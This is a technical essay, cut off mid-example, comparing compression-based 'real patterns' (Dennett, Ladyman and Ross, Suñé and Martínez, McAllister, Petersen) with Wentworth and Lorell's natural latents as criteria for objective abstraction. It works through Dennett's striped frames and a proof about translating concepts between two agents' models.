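# Natural Abstractions and Real Patterns as Criteria for Objective Abstraction

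## Two criteria for an objective abstraction

An abstraction is a concept that stands for many details at once. "Temperature" stands for the motions of many molecules, and "traffic jam" for the positions of many cars. People can also invent silly abstractions. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) defined "Dennett's lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. That point is as well defined as the Earth's centre of gravity, but physicists use centres of gravity and nobody has a use for the lost sock center. The reason seems to lie in the world, and not just in what physicists care about.

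There are two worked-out tests of whether an abstraction is objective. Under the first, which derives from Dennett's paper, an abstraction is real if it compresses data, meaning that a description that uses it takes fewer bits than listing the data one by one. Under the second, which the AI alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell present in *Natural Latents* (2025), an abstraction is objective if separate parts of the world each carry the same information and are otherwise independent of one another. Their motive is partly practical, since an AI system might work with concepts that have no human counterpart, and they want to know when translation is possible.

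### Same predictions, different concepts

Suppose two lamps stand in a window across the street. Each evening, both are on or both are off, with equal probability and independently of other evenings. Alice explains this with a switch that turns both lamps on when it is up and both off when it is down. Bob's explanation is that one gremlin visits the lamps each evening, and that there are eight equally common kinds of gremlin. Four kinds turn both lamps on, and the other four turn both off. As long as Alice and Bob can see only the lamps, they will always make the same predictions.

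The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous. Two models can match on every prediction that anyone could test and still have quite different things inside them, so the evidence underdetermines the choice between them. Wentworth and Lorell open their paper with it. (Quine also held a companion thesis about language, the indeterminacy of translation: two manuals for translating a speaker can both fit everything the speaker does, with no fact to decide between them.)

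How bad is this? The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that the translation version was close to trivial. Two manuals are like Fahrenheit and Celsius, and nobody concludes from the existence of two scales that temperature is unreal. Dennett thought it was worse than that. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who each attribute beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella in order to predict what she will do. Their accounts agree in outline but not point for point, and on some momentous question, such as whether Ella will kill herself, they may bet differently. Each wins some of these bets and loses others, and there may be no pattern in the wins that would let either of them improve. Dennett concluded that two different patterns can be "equally real", with nothing deeper to settle the matter. (Strictly, this goes beyond models that match on every prediction, since Brown and Jones do sometimes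 predict different things.)

Alice and Bob are somewhere in between. Alice has two reasons for thinking that her switch has more to do with the world than Bob's gremlins do. The first is that her model makes the same predictions as his but is simpler. The second is that his model already contains the information in her switch, since the kind of gremlin that came determines which way the switch would point, while the switch's position leaves four kinds of gremlin possible. Very roughly, the compression criterion is a careful version of the first reason, and the natural-latent criterion is a careful version of the second.

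### Counting in bits

Both criteria need a measure of information, and they use different ones.

Wentworth and Lorell use entropy, which is the average number of bits it takes to state a variable's value. If a variable $\Lambda$ takes the value $\lambda$ with probability $p(\lambda)$, its entropy is $H(\Lambda) = -\sum_\lambda p(\lambda)\log_2 p(\lambda)$. Alice's switch has two equally likely positions, so its entropy is 1 bit. Bob's gremlin has eight equally likely kinds, so its entropy is 3 bits. The conditional entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X)$ is the average number of bits still needed to state $\Lambda$ when $X$ is known. It is 2 bits for the gremlin given the switch position, and 0 bits for the switch position given the gremlin.

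The compression tradition mostly uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs a given string. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, give the example of a million-digit string that repeats 01 throughout. The instruction "print '01' half a million times" has 31 characters, or about 250 bits at eight bits each, so the string's complexity is no more than that in a language that accepts such instructions. A record of a million fair coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because a program can do little better than list the tosses. Kolmogorov complexity also has a conditional version, $K(S \mid T)$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs $S$ when given $T$ as input.

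Entropy is defined for a probability distribution, so someone must first specify the probabilities. Kolmogorov complexity is defined for an individual string, but only relative to a description language, which someone must also choose.

### The compression criterion

Dennett asked in what sense beliefs are real, and he began with a much simpler case, striped images made of black and white dots. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than listing it item by item. Conversely, Dennett said that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the item-by-item list, which he called the bit map, even if nobody ever finds that description.

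A list of both lamps' states over a thousand evenings takes 2,000 bits, one per lamp per evening. Someone who notices that the lamps always match can write that down once and then list only the left lamp, which takes a little over 1,000 bits. The match is therefore a real pattern. A log of which gremlin came each evening would take 3,000 bits, more than the original list.

Shortness isn't a sufficient criterion, though. Suppose a fair die comes up six ten times in a row. "Ten sixes" is a short description of those throws, but it is useless for betting on the eleventh (Aames 2021, *Real Pattern Emergence*). Dennett also asked whether one could get rich by betting on a pattern, but as Aames notes, he was never entirely clear about how betting and compression fit together. Aames suggests that a pattern is *present* if it compresses the data, and *real* if it also supports better-than-chance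 predictions about cases not yet observed. Philosophers call such a pattern projectible.

In their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross kept both requirements and added a third, which they called non-redundancy. A real pattern must help with prediction in a way that no other pattern already does. We can predict a thermostat by supposing that it would like the room at 68 degrees and believes it is at 64, but we don't need to talk about beliefs to predict it. By contrast, a chess computer's next move is far harder to predict, perhaps impossible, without considering what the computer is trying to achieve. Indispensability is a better name for this requirement, for reasons explained below.

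Indispensable for whom? If the answer is "for people", then what is real depends on how much error people will put up with, and Ladyman and Ross thought this made patterns into mere instruments. Their answer was: for any physically possible computer. On their full definition a pattern is real if

- it is projectible, and
- it has a model that carries information about at least one pattern $P$ in a more efficient encoding than the bit map of $P$, where no physically possible device could project $P$ by computing information about some other, simpler real pattern.

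(They measure efficiency and simplicity by "logical depth", which is the number of steps it takes to compute something from its shortest program. Most other authors use the length of the program.)

The appeal to physically possible computers has drawn criticism. Aames objects that the limits of computation would then depend on the available energy. Nobody knows the total energy of the universe, and the choice of any smaller region is arbitrary. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, argues that a test for which structures the world contains can't rely on current physics, because current physics is already a view about which structures the world contains.

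The definition also has a technical flaw. Suñé and Martínez restate it with Kolmogorov complexity, leaving out projectibility. A pattern $P$ is real if there is some dataset $D$ such that $P$ carries information about $D$, meaning $K(D) - K(D \mid P) > 0$, and no simpler pattern is enough to reproduce $D$ completely. Their counterexample joins three random strings of 200 megabytes each into a string $A$, and $D$ is $A$ written out twice. The first of the three strings, $A_1$, is a real pattern in $D$, as it should be. Another string, $Q$, is $A_1$ followed by 200 megabytes of unrelated noise. $Q$ helps reconstruct $D$ as much as $A_1$ does, since a program can discard the noise. No pattern simpler than $Q$ can reproduce $D$ alone, because that takes about 600 megabytes and $Q$ has only 400. So $Q$ also counts as a real pattern, even though half of it is noise.

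They repair this by comparing patterns with each other. $Q$ is dispensable if there is a simpler pattern $P$ such that $K(D \mid P, Q) = K(D \mid P)$, meaning that adding $Q$ to $P$ does not shorten the description of $D$. By this definition, $A_1$ makes $Q$ dispensable. This seems to be what Ladyman and Ross intended, and it is the clearest available statement of indispensability.

More recently, Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up* drops the technical machinery and describes a real pattern as something that figures indispensably in projectible generalisations that predict and explain how the world behaves. He offers this as an alternative to Quine's test for what exists, which is whether our best overall scientific theory quantifies over it. He also requires, as Dennett does not, that real objects in science show up in several independent kinds of data. For example, scientists came to accept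 atoms when quite different experiments gave matching values for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. This requirement is much closer to Wentworth and Lorell's criterion than anything about short descriptions is.

### The natural-latent criterion

Wentworth and Lorell begin with observables $X_1, \dots, X_n$, the separate parts of the world (or of the data) that somebody wants to abstract over. A latent $\Lambda$, like the switch or the gremlin, is an unobserved model variable that helps explain the observables. It is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

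**Mediation.** The observables are independent of one another given the latent:

$$P[X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda] = \prod_i P[X_i \mid \Lambda]$$

**Redundancy.** Each observable is enough, alone, to fix the latent:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) = 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

A latent satisfies mediation if it accounts for everything the observables have in common, and redundancy if it contains nothing else. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a photograph of a bike, in which any one of many small patches shows the bike's colour.

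Alice's switch passes both criteria. It passes mediation because its position determines the state of both lamps, so the lamps share no further information once the position is known. It passes redundancy because either lamp alone reveals the position. Bob's gremlin also determines the state of both lamps, so it passes mediation, but it fails redundancy because a lit lamp is compatible with four kinds of gremlin, and $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$ is 2 bits. A constant passes redundancy trivially but fails mediation because it does not explain why the lamps match.

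The criteria rarely hold exactly in real cases, so each has an approximate version with a tolerance $\epsilon$. Approximate redundancy requires $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon$. For approximate mediation, $\epsilon$ bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and one in which the observables are independent given the latent. This divergence is the average number of extra bits used when encoding the data as if the independence were exact.

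The natural-latent criterion is the view that an abstraction is objective if it is a natural latent over some parts of the world. The main argument for it is a theorem about translation between two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same observables. According to the theorem, Alice can be sure of finding a latent in Bob's model, whatever latents he uses to explain the observables, if and only if that latent is natural.

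An exact natural latent exists only if the observables become independent given some quantity that can be read off each of them with certainty. Suppose the wiring in the window is bad and the lamps match on only nine evenings in ten. Every combination of on and off now occurs sometimes, so only a constant can be read off each lamp with certainty, and the lamps are not independent given a constant. The obvious approximate candidate is the state of the left lamp, but it is a poor one, because someone who sees only the right lamp is missing about 0.47 of its 1 bit. The record can still be compressed by listing the left lamp's states and then the exceptions, which takes about 1,470 bits for a thousand evenings, compared with 2,000 for the bit map. The two criteria therefore differ, since a loose correlation can be a good real pattern but a bad natural latent.

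None of this shows that the world has many natural latents or that any mind uses them. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the empirical claim that the world does have many, and that many kinds of mind converge on them. Wentworth's slides for the Topos Institute present the part about the world as an empirical claim that we can choose chunks of the world so that a low-dimensional summary of each chunk captures everything in it that is relevant far away. The 2025 update of *The Plan*, his outline of the research programme, has a "territory" prong on physical systems and a "mind-first" prong on trained networks.

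The hypothesis could turn out false. Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes an extreme failure, in which an AI system's concepts are so alien that a faithful translation of a human concept might not fit inside the system. Wentworth and Lorell think the evidence so far favors the hypothesis, since babies learn new words from a handful of examples and different neural networks seem to arrive at similar internal representations. Their theorems don't depend on any of this, and their argument for why minds should converge is only intuitive. Roughly, a system that has to pass the information it uses for prediction through a narrow channel will tend to keep the smallest variable that is enough for those predictions, and a natural latent, when one exists, is the smallest.

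So the criterion could hold without the hypothesis, or the hypothesis without the criterion. Natural latents might be the right account of objectivity but be rare. Or minds might converge on the same concepts for a more ordinary reason, such as having learned from the same data, even if those concepts are not natural latents over anything.

### "Redundancy" has two opposite uses

The two criteria don't contradict each other, although Ladyman and Ross exclude redundant patterns and Wentworth and Lorell exclude latents that aren't redundant.

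Ladyman and Ross call a concept redundant, and would remove it from the list of concepts, if another concept on the list already serves its purpose. Wentworth and Lorell call information redundant if it can be recovered from any of several places in the world. An earlier post, *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, describes a good abstraction as "highly redundant", meaning that it appears in many different places and is useful for prediction in any of them. The switch position is redundant in this sense because either lamp reveals it. The gremlins are redundant in Ladyman and Ross's sense because anyone who has the concept of the switch can drop them and lose nothing. An abstraction can easily be indispensable on Ladyman and Ross's list *because* its information is available in many places.

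Suñé and Martínez add to the confusion in their paper about Ladyman and Ross's account. They explain compression by saying that patterns correspond to redundancies in a dataset, which is closer to Wentworth and Lorell's usage. From here on, "redundancy" always means the condition $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) = 0$ or its approximate version, and "indispensability" means Ladyman and Ross's condition.

The two literatures have developed mostly separately. Wentworth and Lorell cite Quine but not Dennett. In the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Tyler Millhouse, who edited a new MIT Press volume on Dennett's idea with Don Ross and Steve Petersen, says the philosophical literature has grown rapidly over the last decade. No author seems to have compared the two criteria in detail, though Petersen is well placed to do so, since he gave a talk on abstractions and patterns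 at a real-patterns workshop in 2022 and at an AI alignment conference in 2024.

### What "observer-independent" could mean

An objective abstraction is supposed to be independent of the observer. "Independent of the observer" can mean at least three things, and a criterion can meet one of these senses without meeting the others, so the worked cases that follow check both criteria against all three.

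One criterion is *language-independence*, which means that the verdict does not change with the code or programming language used for the description. Kolmogorov complexity nearly meets it. As Suñé and Martínez explain, a change of language shifts the complexity of every string by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. This constant hardly matters for a very long record, but it might matter for a short one, since a contrived language could have a one-letter command for a particular string. The usual reply is to insist on a small and simple universal machine as the reference. Entropy doesn't involve a programming language, so Alice can rename "up" and "down" and the switch still has 1 bit.

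Another is *agreement between observers*, which means that any two observers who satisfy the criterion have concepts that translate into each other. Brown and Jones lack this. Each has a compact account of Ella that predicts well, and neither is mistaken by Dennett's standards, but no dictionary translates one account into the other, and no choice of programming language would change that. Wentworth and Lorell set out to secure agreement, and they do, given their assumptions.

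The third sense, *independence from starting choices*, concerns those assumptions. Applying either criterion requires first choosing some data, and natural latents also require a division of the data into observables and a probability distribution. McAllister holds that the distinction between real and bogus patterns must depend solely on how the world is, and not on anyone's interests or conventions. He argues that neither compression nor prediction can meet this standard, and that one should therefore count every pattern as real. Suñé and Martínez move in the same direction when they concede that any random string counts as a real pattern in a dataset consisting of that string written twice.

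The natural-latent criterion has a similar problem. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents already share their predictions and can agree on a way to divide what they see into observables. The natural latents can depend on this division, even when the system and the probabilities stay the same. Suppose we have a record of the lamps with good wiring over a thousand evenings. If we divide the record by lamp, so that everything the left lamp did is one observable and everything the right lamp did is the other, the full history of the switch is a natural latent with 1,000 bits. If we divide the same record by evening, the observables are independent of each other, so the only natural latent is a constant, with 0 bits.

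## Dennett's striped images and where the observer enters compression

Dennett tried out his definition on six small images, which he called frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One computer program made all six by alternating ten black dots with ten white dots along every row, which gives five black bars with white gaps between them. He named this pattern *bar code*. The program also added random noise. Frame D has hardly any, frames A and C have 25%, and frame F has so much that nobody can see any bars. Below, 25% noise means that each dot independently has a one-in-four chance of being the wrong colour.

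### What the stripes save

The bit map of a frame takes 900 bits, one per dot. To use bar code instead, a sender describes the bars once and then lists the exceptions, as Dennett does for frame D ("dots 57, 88, . . ."). Picking out one dot among 900 takes 10 bits, so at 1% noise the nine or so exceptions take 90 bits. At 10% noise there are about 90 exceptions, and the list takes 900 bits, as many as the bit map.

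A better method is to go through the dots in order, record whether each one is an exception, and compress that record. If each dot is an exception with probability $p$, the record has an entropy per dot of

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain the theorem that the best code for the whole record has an average length within one bit of the record's entropy. The exceptions therefore take about $900\,h(p)$ bits, and bar code saves $1 - h(p)$ bits per dot, before subtracting the bits needed to describe the bars once.

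| Noise | Exceptions, bits per dot | Saving, bits per dot | Saving on 900 dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.919 | 827 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.531 | 478 |
| 25% | 0.811 | 0.189 | 170 |
| 33% | 0.915 | 0.085 | 77 |
| 40% | 0.971 | 0.029 | 26 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 50% noise the saving is zero, because every dot is then equally likely to be black or white, whatever colour the bars would have given it. (Above 50% the saving comes back. A frame with 75% noise is a photographic negative of bar code with 25% noise.)

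For Dennett, whether a pattern is present depends on the data, not on the process that produced them. He resists saying that frame F contains hidden bars, even though it came from the same program as the other frames, because he thinks "indiscernible pattern" is close to a contradiction in terms. He makes the converse point with further images, made by a program that scattered black dots around five centres and then repeatedly picked a few neighbouring dots and gave them all their majority colour. Fairly sharp bars emerged, and Dennett thinks it can be quite rational to describe the result as bar code, though the program had no rule for drawing bars.

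On Dennett's definition, a pattern can be real even if no one can see it, though the observer matters in another way. If we cut frame B into groups of four dots and write each group as a hexadecimal digit, the result looks random to a human reader. Dennett thinks the pattern is still there and that creatures with other senses might spot it at once.

### Jones and Brown

Before discussing Ella, Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the bar code pattern and allows for a lot of noise. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated rule and is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says that his pattern is more real and that Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones answers that Brown has to work very hard for each prediction, while his sloppier method lets him place more bets and get just as rich.

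As with Ella, Dennett thinks neither of them has to be wrong. Both patterns allow a shorter description than the bit map, and both can be used to make money. Which is better depends on how quickly someone can apply the pattern, how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort is available. He adds that we rarely make this choice deliberately, because evolution and culture have mostly made it for us. Scientists also make this choice, for example when they use Newton's mechanics in a calculation where Einstein's would be more accurate.

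Part of the dispute has an objective answer, though. Suppose Jones accepts 25% noise. His exceptions take 0.81 bits per dot and Brown's take 0.29, a difference of about 470 bits over 900 dots. If Brown can state his extra rule in fewer than 470 bits, his total description is shorter than Jones's. If the same regularity runs through a hundred frames, that limit rises to about 47,000 bits. So anyone who wants the shortest total description should side with Jones when data are scarce and with Brown when they are plentiful.

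This doesn't fully answer Jones, whose main complaint was about the labour of calculation, which a count of bits leaves out. It also assumes that everybody wants to reproduce the frame exactly, and Dennett points out that people often don't. Someone who wants an exact copy of frame A has to say "bar code" and list all the exceptions. Someone who cares how noisy the frame is, but not where the noise falls, can say "bar code with 25% noise", and for that person frames A and C have the same pattern. Someone else may ignore the noise and just say "bar code".

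These looser descriptions are much shorter than the frame, but nobody could rebuild the frame from them, so they aren't compressions in the strict sense. A related worry applies to Dennett's larger argument, which treats simple high-level models as compressed versions of a system's detailed behaviour. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Tyler Millhouse argues that the practice of data science complicates this reading and undermines the traditional justification for real patterns.

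### Choosing a language

The observer also picks the description language. Dennett considers the obvious cheat of naming the frames A to F and "transmitting" a frame by sending its letter. He replies that a description has to belong to a general system, and that a system with a name for every possible 900-dot frame needs names of up to 900 bits.

This rules out less than it seems to. A code could use the single digit 0 for frame F, and a 1 followed by a bit map for any other frame. This code is completely general, and it adds only one bit to the description of every other frame. But it shortens the description of frame F, which has no visible pattern, from 900 bits to 1.

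The usual defence is the constant bound on the effect of changing languages, known as the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal programming languages $U$ and $V$, it guarantees a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

Grünwald and Vitányi show this for LISP and Java. It is possible to write a LISP program that translates Java into LISP. A short Java program for $x$ therefore gives a fairly short LISP program for $x$, which consists of the translator followed by the Java program. The extra length is at most twice the length of the translator (the doubling comes from marking where the translator ends), and it doesn't depend on $x$. The same argument works from LISP to Java.

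The constant $c$ is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything about a single frame. A translator of only 450 bits, or 56 characters, would already make the bound 900 bits, as large as the whole frame, and real translators are much longer. The choice of language can therefore easily change the verdict on a frame. Dennett's phrase for the bars, "ten rows of ninety: ten black followed by ten white, etc.", has 57 characters, or 456 bits at eight bits per character, but at 25% noise the bars save only 170 bits. Our description of frame A is therefore longer than the bit map if we spell the phrase out in full, but shorter in a language with a short command for stripes.

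Two facts limit this problem. First, the saving grows with the amount of data, while $c$ stays fixed. A striped image with a million dots and 25% noise saves about 189,000 bits, and Dennett thought of each frame as a small window on a much larger body of data. Second, in any given language, at most one string in $2^k$ has a program $k$ bits shorter than the string. An observer who has already seen a frame can design a language that compresses it well, but if the observer chooses the language first, chance will almost never produce a saving of 100 bits.

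### Does every split count?

McAllister thinks the problem goes much deeper than the choice of language. For him, a pattern is any component of a dataset that reproduces the data when we add a remainder to it. We can write a dataset $E$ as $A + R_A$, as $B + R_B$, and so on without end. For frame A, we can take any 900-dot picture, such as a checkerboard, and list the dots where the frame differs from it. The picture and the list together reproduce the frame exactly, and this works for all $2^{900}$ possible pictures.

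In practice, scientists split the same data in several ways. McAllister's example is the height of the sea. The Earth's rotation raises the sea about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles. Uneven gravity makes it about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents and winds account for much smaller differences, such as the 20 centimetres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. As with Jones and Brown, the simplest pattern leaves large remainders and the more complicated patterns leave smaller ones.

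If some patterns are bogus, there must be a way to tell which. McAllister's objections to Dennett's two tests are these:

- *Prediction.* A pattern that "fails" on new data is still present in the new data, only with more noise than before. To call it unreal is to impose a noise threshold, and people choose thresholds.
- *Compression.* Suppose that some cause in the world produces a pattern $P$, and that $P$ compresses the data best. If we rearrange the *other* causes, we can change the noise around $P$ until a bogus pattern $Q$ compresses the data better. The cause of $P$ is still operating, but the verdict has changed.

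He argues that every pattern is real because the world causes the whole dataset, so it must cause every component of it, including what researchers dismiss as noise. For instance, astronomers studying starlight ignored the lines that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere had added to their records, but a later researcher used those lines to find out how ozone levels had changed over the twentieth century.

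McAllister's argument about compression seems right as far as it goes. Frame F illustrates it, since the program for stripes produced the frame but left no trace of them. So compression is a poor test of which causes were operating. But Dennett had already accepted this when he declined to find a pattern in frame F. He wanted to know whether the data contain any order that someone could exploit, whereas McAllister wants to know which patterns are evidence of causes.

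The conclusion that *all* patterns are real is harder to accept. On McAllister's definition, the checkerboard is a component of every possible frame, so finding it in frame A gives us no information about how that frame came about. Only the remainder can provide that information, because it is small for some frames and large for others.

Petersen includes the remainder in his definition of a pattern in *Multiple Patterns, Multiple Explanations*, which replies to a similar objection from a 2007 paper by McAllister. For Petersen, a program is a pattern in some data only if the program and its noise term are together shorter than the data. The checkerboard disagrees with about half the dots in frame A, so listing the exceptions saves nothing over sending the frame dot by dot, and the sender must also describe the checkerboard. The checkerboard is therefore not a pattern in frame A. This limit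 on noise comes from comparing lengths, whereas a limit of 10% might be a matter of taste, although the exact break-even point depends on the description language.

Petersen also denies that anyone can keep extracting patterns from the remainder forever, since the best possible compression leaves an incompressible noise term. He does accept that one dataset can have several patterns. In a series of temperatures, the daily cycle and the yearly cycle each help to compress what the other leaves as noise, so we should use both. But a yearly cycle competes with a model that combines the yearly cycle and climate change, because the combined model already contains the simpler one. We might choose either for some purpose but would never use the two together. Jones's and Brown's descriptions compete in the same way, since Brown's rule contains bar code.

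### Padding and over-interpretation

Petersen's condition still allows patterns with useless extras if the patterns compress well enough to offset them. The dispensability test of Suñé and Martínez, which uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity, removes these patterns. For example, bar code with a small irrelevant drawing attached is dispensable given the plain bars. The test doesn't settle the argument between Jones and Brown, though, because both of their patterns pass. Brown's rule shortens the description more than bar code can, and bar code is simpler than Brown's rule.

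They also consider a method that does fix the boundary between pattern and noise. We look for a set of strings of which the data are a typical member, then describe the set, followed by the position of the data within it. For a frame with 225 exceptions, the set could be all frames that differ from bar code in exactly 225 dots, and picking out one of them takes about 725 bits. The best such two-part description is about as short as any description of the data can be.

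Suñé and Martínez don't think this identifies patterns the way scientists do, because it extracts every regularity in the data at once. Biologists study partial regularities, such as the stretches of DNA called CpG islands, which are far from enough to reconstruct a genome. They also study patterns that are partly accidental. In some stretches of the worm *C. elegans*'s DNA, clusters of the bases A and T recur about every ten bases, and these clusters seem to affect which inserted genes the worm's germ cells can express. The spacing may be ten rather than twenty largely by chance, but biologists care about the clusters, including their accidental features.

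On Suñé and Martínez's account, the observer still enters through the choice of language, which matters most for simple patterns. The information that a pattern $P$ carries about the data, $K(D) - K(D \mid P)$, can't exceed the length of $P$ by more than a constant, since a program for $D$ can always include $P$. Suppose the code describing the bars takes 20 bits in some language. The bars save 170 bits compared with the bit map, but being given them in advance saves at most about 20, because the shortest program for the frame would have used them anyway. A change of language could easily outweigh a 20-bit saving. This problem doesn't arise in Suñé and Martínez's own example, where the patterns are enormous.

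The choice of data also depends on the observer. If we crop frame D to its first ten columns, we get an almost solid black square with no bars to find. Suñé and Martínez require the dataset to be *bona fide*, meaning that it comes from the world through actual research. They call a fuller account of what makes a dataset bona fide a central question for any theory like Dennett's, and leave it open.

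Millhouse instead holds that the more complex an interpretation we need to find a pattern, the less real the pattern is likely to be, as the Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns* reports. The complexity of an interpretation is roughly the length of the program that carries it out. The bars in the hexadecimal version of frame B do well because a very short program turns the digits back into dots. We could also "find" clean bars in frame F, but the program would need about 900 bits to record which dots to correct, so nearly all of the pattern would come from the interpreter.

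This makes reality a matter of degree, so it needs no threshold. It is also a good answer to the worry that one can read anything into anything. But someone still has to choose a language for the interpreting program and decide which measurements the program starts from.

### The same image in two halves

The natural-latent criterion doesn't apply to a single frame, because it requires probabilities. If everyone knew in advance that the template was bar code, the template would have zero entropy, and the parts of the image would share no information about it.

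Suppose there are many frames, each with nine vertical bands that are ten dots wide. Each band is black or white with equal probability, which gives 512 possible templates and 9 bits of entropy. Dennett's bar code is one of these templates. Noise then flips each dot with a probability of 25%. The two observables are the top five rows and the bottom five rows of a frame. Wentworth and Lorell similarly split 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias into two observables of 500 rolls each, because large chunks give much better error bounds than single rolls.

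The template satisfies mediation exactly, because once we know it, only noise is left, and the noise in the top half is independent of the noise in the bottom half.

For redundancy, we need to recover the template from either half alone. Each half has 50 dots from each band, so we can take a majority vote. The vote goes wrong if noise has changed more than 25 of the 50 dots, or if it has changed exactly 25 and we break the tie the wrong way:

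$$\sum_{k=26}^{50}\binom{50}{k}0.25^{k}\,0.75^{50-k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\binom{50}{25}0.25^{25}\,0.75^{25} \approx 0.00008$$

That is about one band in 12,000, and the chance of misreading at least one of the nine bands is about 1 in 1,400. Someone who sees one half is missing about 0.003 of the template's 9 bits of entropy. The template is therefore a very good approximate natural latent.

Poorer and richer latents do worse. If a latent leaves out the colour of one band, the two halves still share about 1 bit that it doesn't account for, so it fails mediation. If a latent adds the full list of exceptions, it fails redundancy badly, because the top half gives no clue to the noise in the bottom half, and that noise has about 365 bits of entropy. (If the noise *rate* varied from frame to frame, both halves would carry information about it, and the latent would have to include a rough value for it.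 This is close to Dennett's "bar code with 25% noise".)

Natural latents give Jones and Brown a single answer, which Dennett couldn't, because any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other. If Brown's regularity differs from frame to frame, but within a frame runs through all the rows and is easy to detect in either half, then the bands alone fail mediation and the natural latent includes Brown's rule. If the regularity is confined to the top rows, it can't be detected from the bottom half, and the natural latent is Jones's template. In either case, Jones can still argue that his method takes less work.

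The two criteria agree at 50% noise, where neither half reveals anything about the template, but they differ slightly below that. At 40% noise, the template still saves 26 bits and takes 9 to describe, so it is barely a real pattern. But the majority vote misreads each band about 8% of the time, and it gets at least one of the nine bands wrong about half the time.

All this depends on the division into rows. If we cut the image into left and right halves, they share only the middle band. The natural latent is then the colour of that band, which is 1 bit instead of 9. If we treat each of the ten rows as a separate observable, the template stays the same, but a vote among ten dots misreads a band about 5% of the time.

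It also depends on the distribution over templates, but modest disagreements about the probabilities hardly matter. In a typical group of 50 dots, dots of the right colour outnumber the others by 25. Each extra dot triples the odds, so the evidence favours the right colour by about 850 billion to one, which would outweigh almost any prior opinion about the band.

The result changes with a different *family* of templates, in which each of the ninety columns, rather than each band, is independently black or white. Bar code is still a possible template, and the image might be exactly the same. But someone who sees one half now has only five dots to judge each column by. The vote is wrong about 10% of the time, which leaves them missing about 35 of the template's 90 bits.

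This choice is closely related to the choice of a language. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that any complete code corresponds to a probability distribution, in which an item with a codeword of $\ell$ bits has probability $2^{-\ell}$. Assuming independent bands amounts to using a language in which a template takes 9 bits, and assuming independent columns amounts to using one in which it takes 90. Bar code is a real pattern in frame A in both languages, because it saves 170 bits on the exceptions, a net saving of 80 bits even with the longer template. The natural-latent criterion is therefore more sensitive here than the real-pattern criterion to what the observer assumes. More data would help, as it does with the invariance theorem. With a hundred rows instead of ten, each half would have 50 dots per column, and the vote would be as reliable for columns as it was for bands.

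## Coin flips and when one agent's concepts translate into another's

Bob's gremlins contain Alice's switch, but we had to look inside both models to see this. Usually Alice can't look inside Bob's. She wants to choose a concept and know in advance that Bob's model contains it, whatever that model is like. Wentworth and Lorell worked out when she can do this.

Alice and Bob each model two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They give the same probability to every combination of values, though they may disagree about the rest of the world. Alice explains the observables with a latent $\Lambda_A$ and Bob with a latent $\Lambda_B$. Both latents are *mediators*, meaning that each satisfies mediation in its owner's model. Alice wants $\Lambda_A$ to be a function of $\Lambda_B$, so that someone who knew only the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers.

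### The proof

Suppose Alice's latent satisfies redundancy, so that $\Lambda_A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Bob may never have thought about $\Lambda_A$, but he makes the same predictions as Alice, so he is also certain that $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

Now fix any value $\lambda$ of Bob's latent. Given $\lambda$, the observables are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But these are the same variable. For any value $a$,

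$$P[\Lambda_A = a \mid \lambda] = P[f_1(X_1) = a \mid \lambda]\; P[f_2(X_2) = a \mid \lambda] = P[\Lambda_A = a \mid \lambda]^2.$$

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so once we know Bob's latent, Alice's latent has just one possible value, which is what she wanted.

The proof also shows how to translate a value of Bob's latent. His model generates an example of $X_1$ from that value, and applying $f_1$ to the example gives the translation. Any example works, because they all give the same answer.

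There is an approximate version as well. Write $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda_B)$ for the number of bits that the observables still share when we know Bob's latent, which is the mediation error. Then

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \;\le\; H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda_A \mid X_2) + I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda_B).$$

This follows from splitting Bob's uncertainty about $\Lambda_A$ into two parts: what would remain if he saw $X_1$, and what seeing $X_1$ would remove. The first part is at most $H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1)$. For the second, $X_2$ almost fixes $\Lambda_A$, so any information $X_1$ could add about $\Lambda_A$ is information it shares with $X_2$, apart from an error of $H(\Lambda_A \mid X_2)$. Given Bob's latent, the information $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share is just the mediation error. Wentworth and Lorell state the bound as $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, where $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$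 is the larger of the two redundancy errors.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable

Suppose a dealer picks a suit at random, takes two sets of the thirteen cards in that suit, and deals one card from each set. The two cards are the observables, and the suit is a 2-bit natural latent because either card shows it and the ranks are independent.

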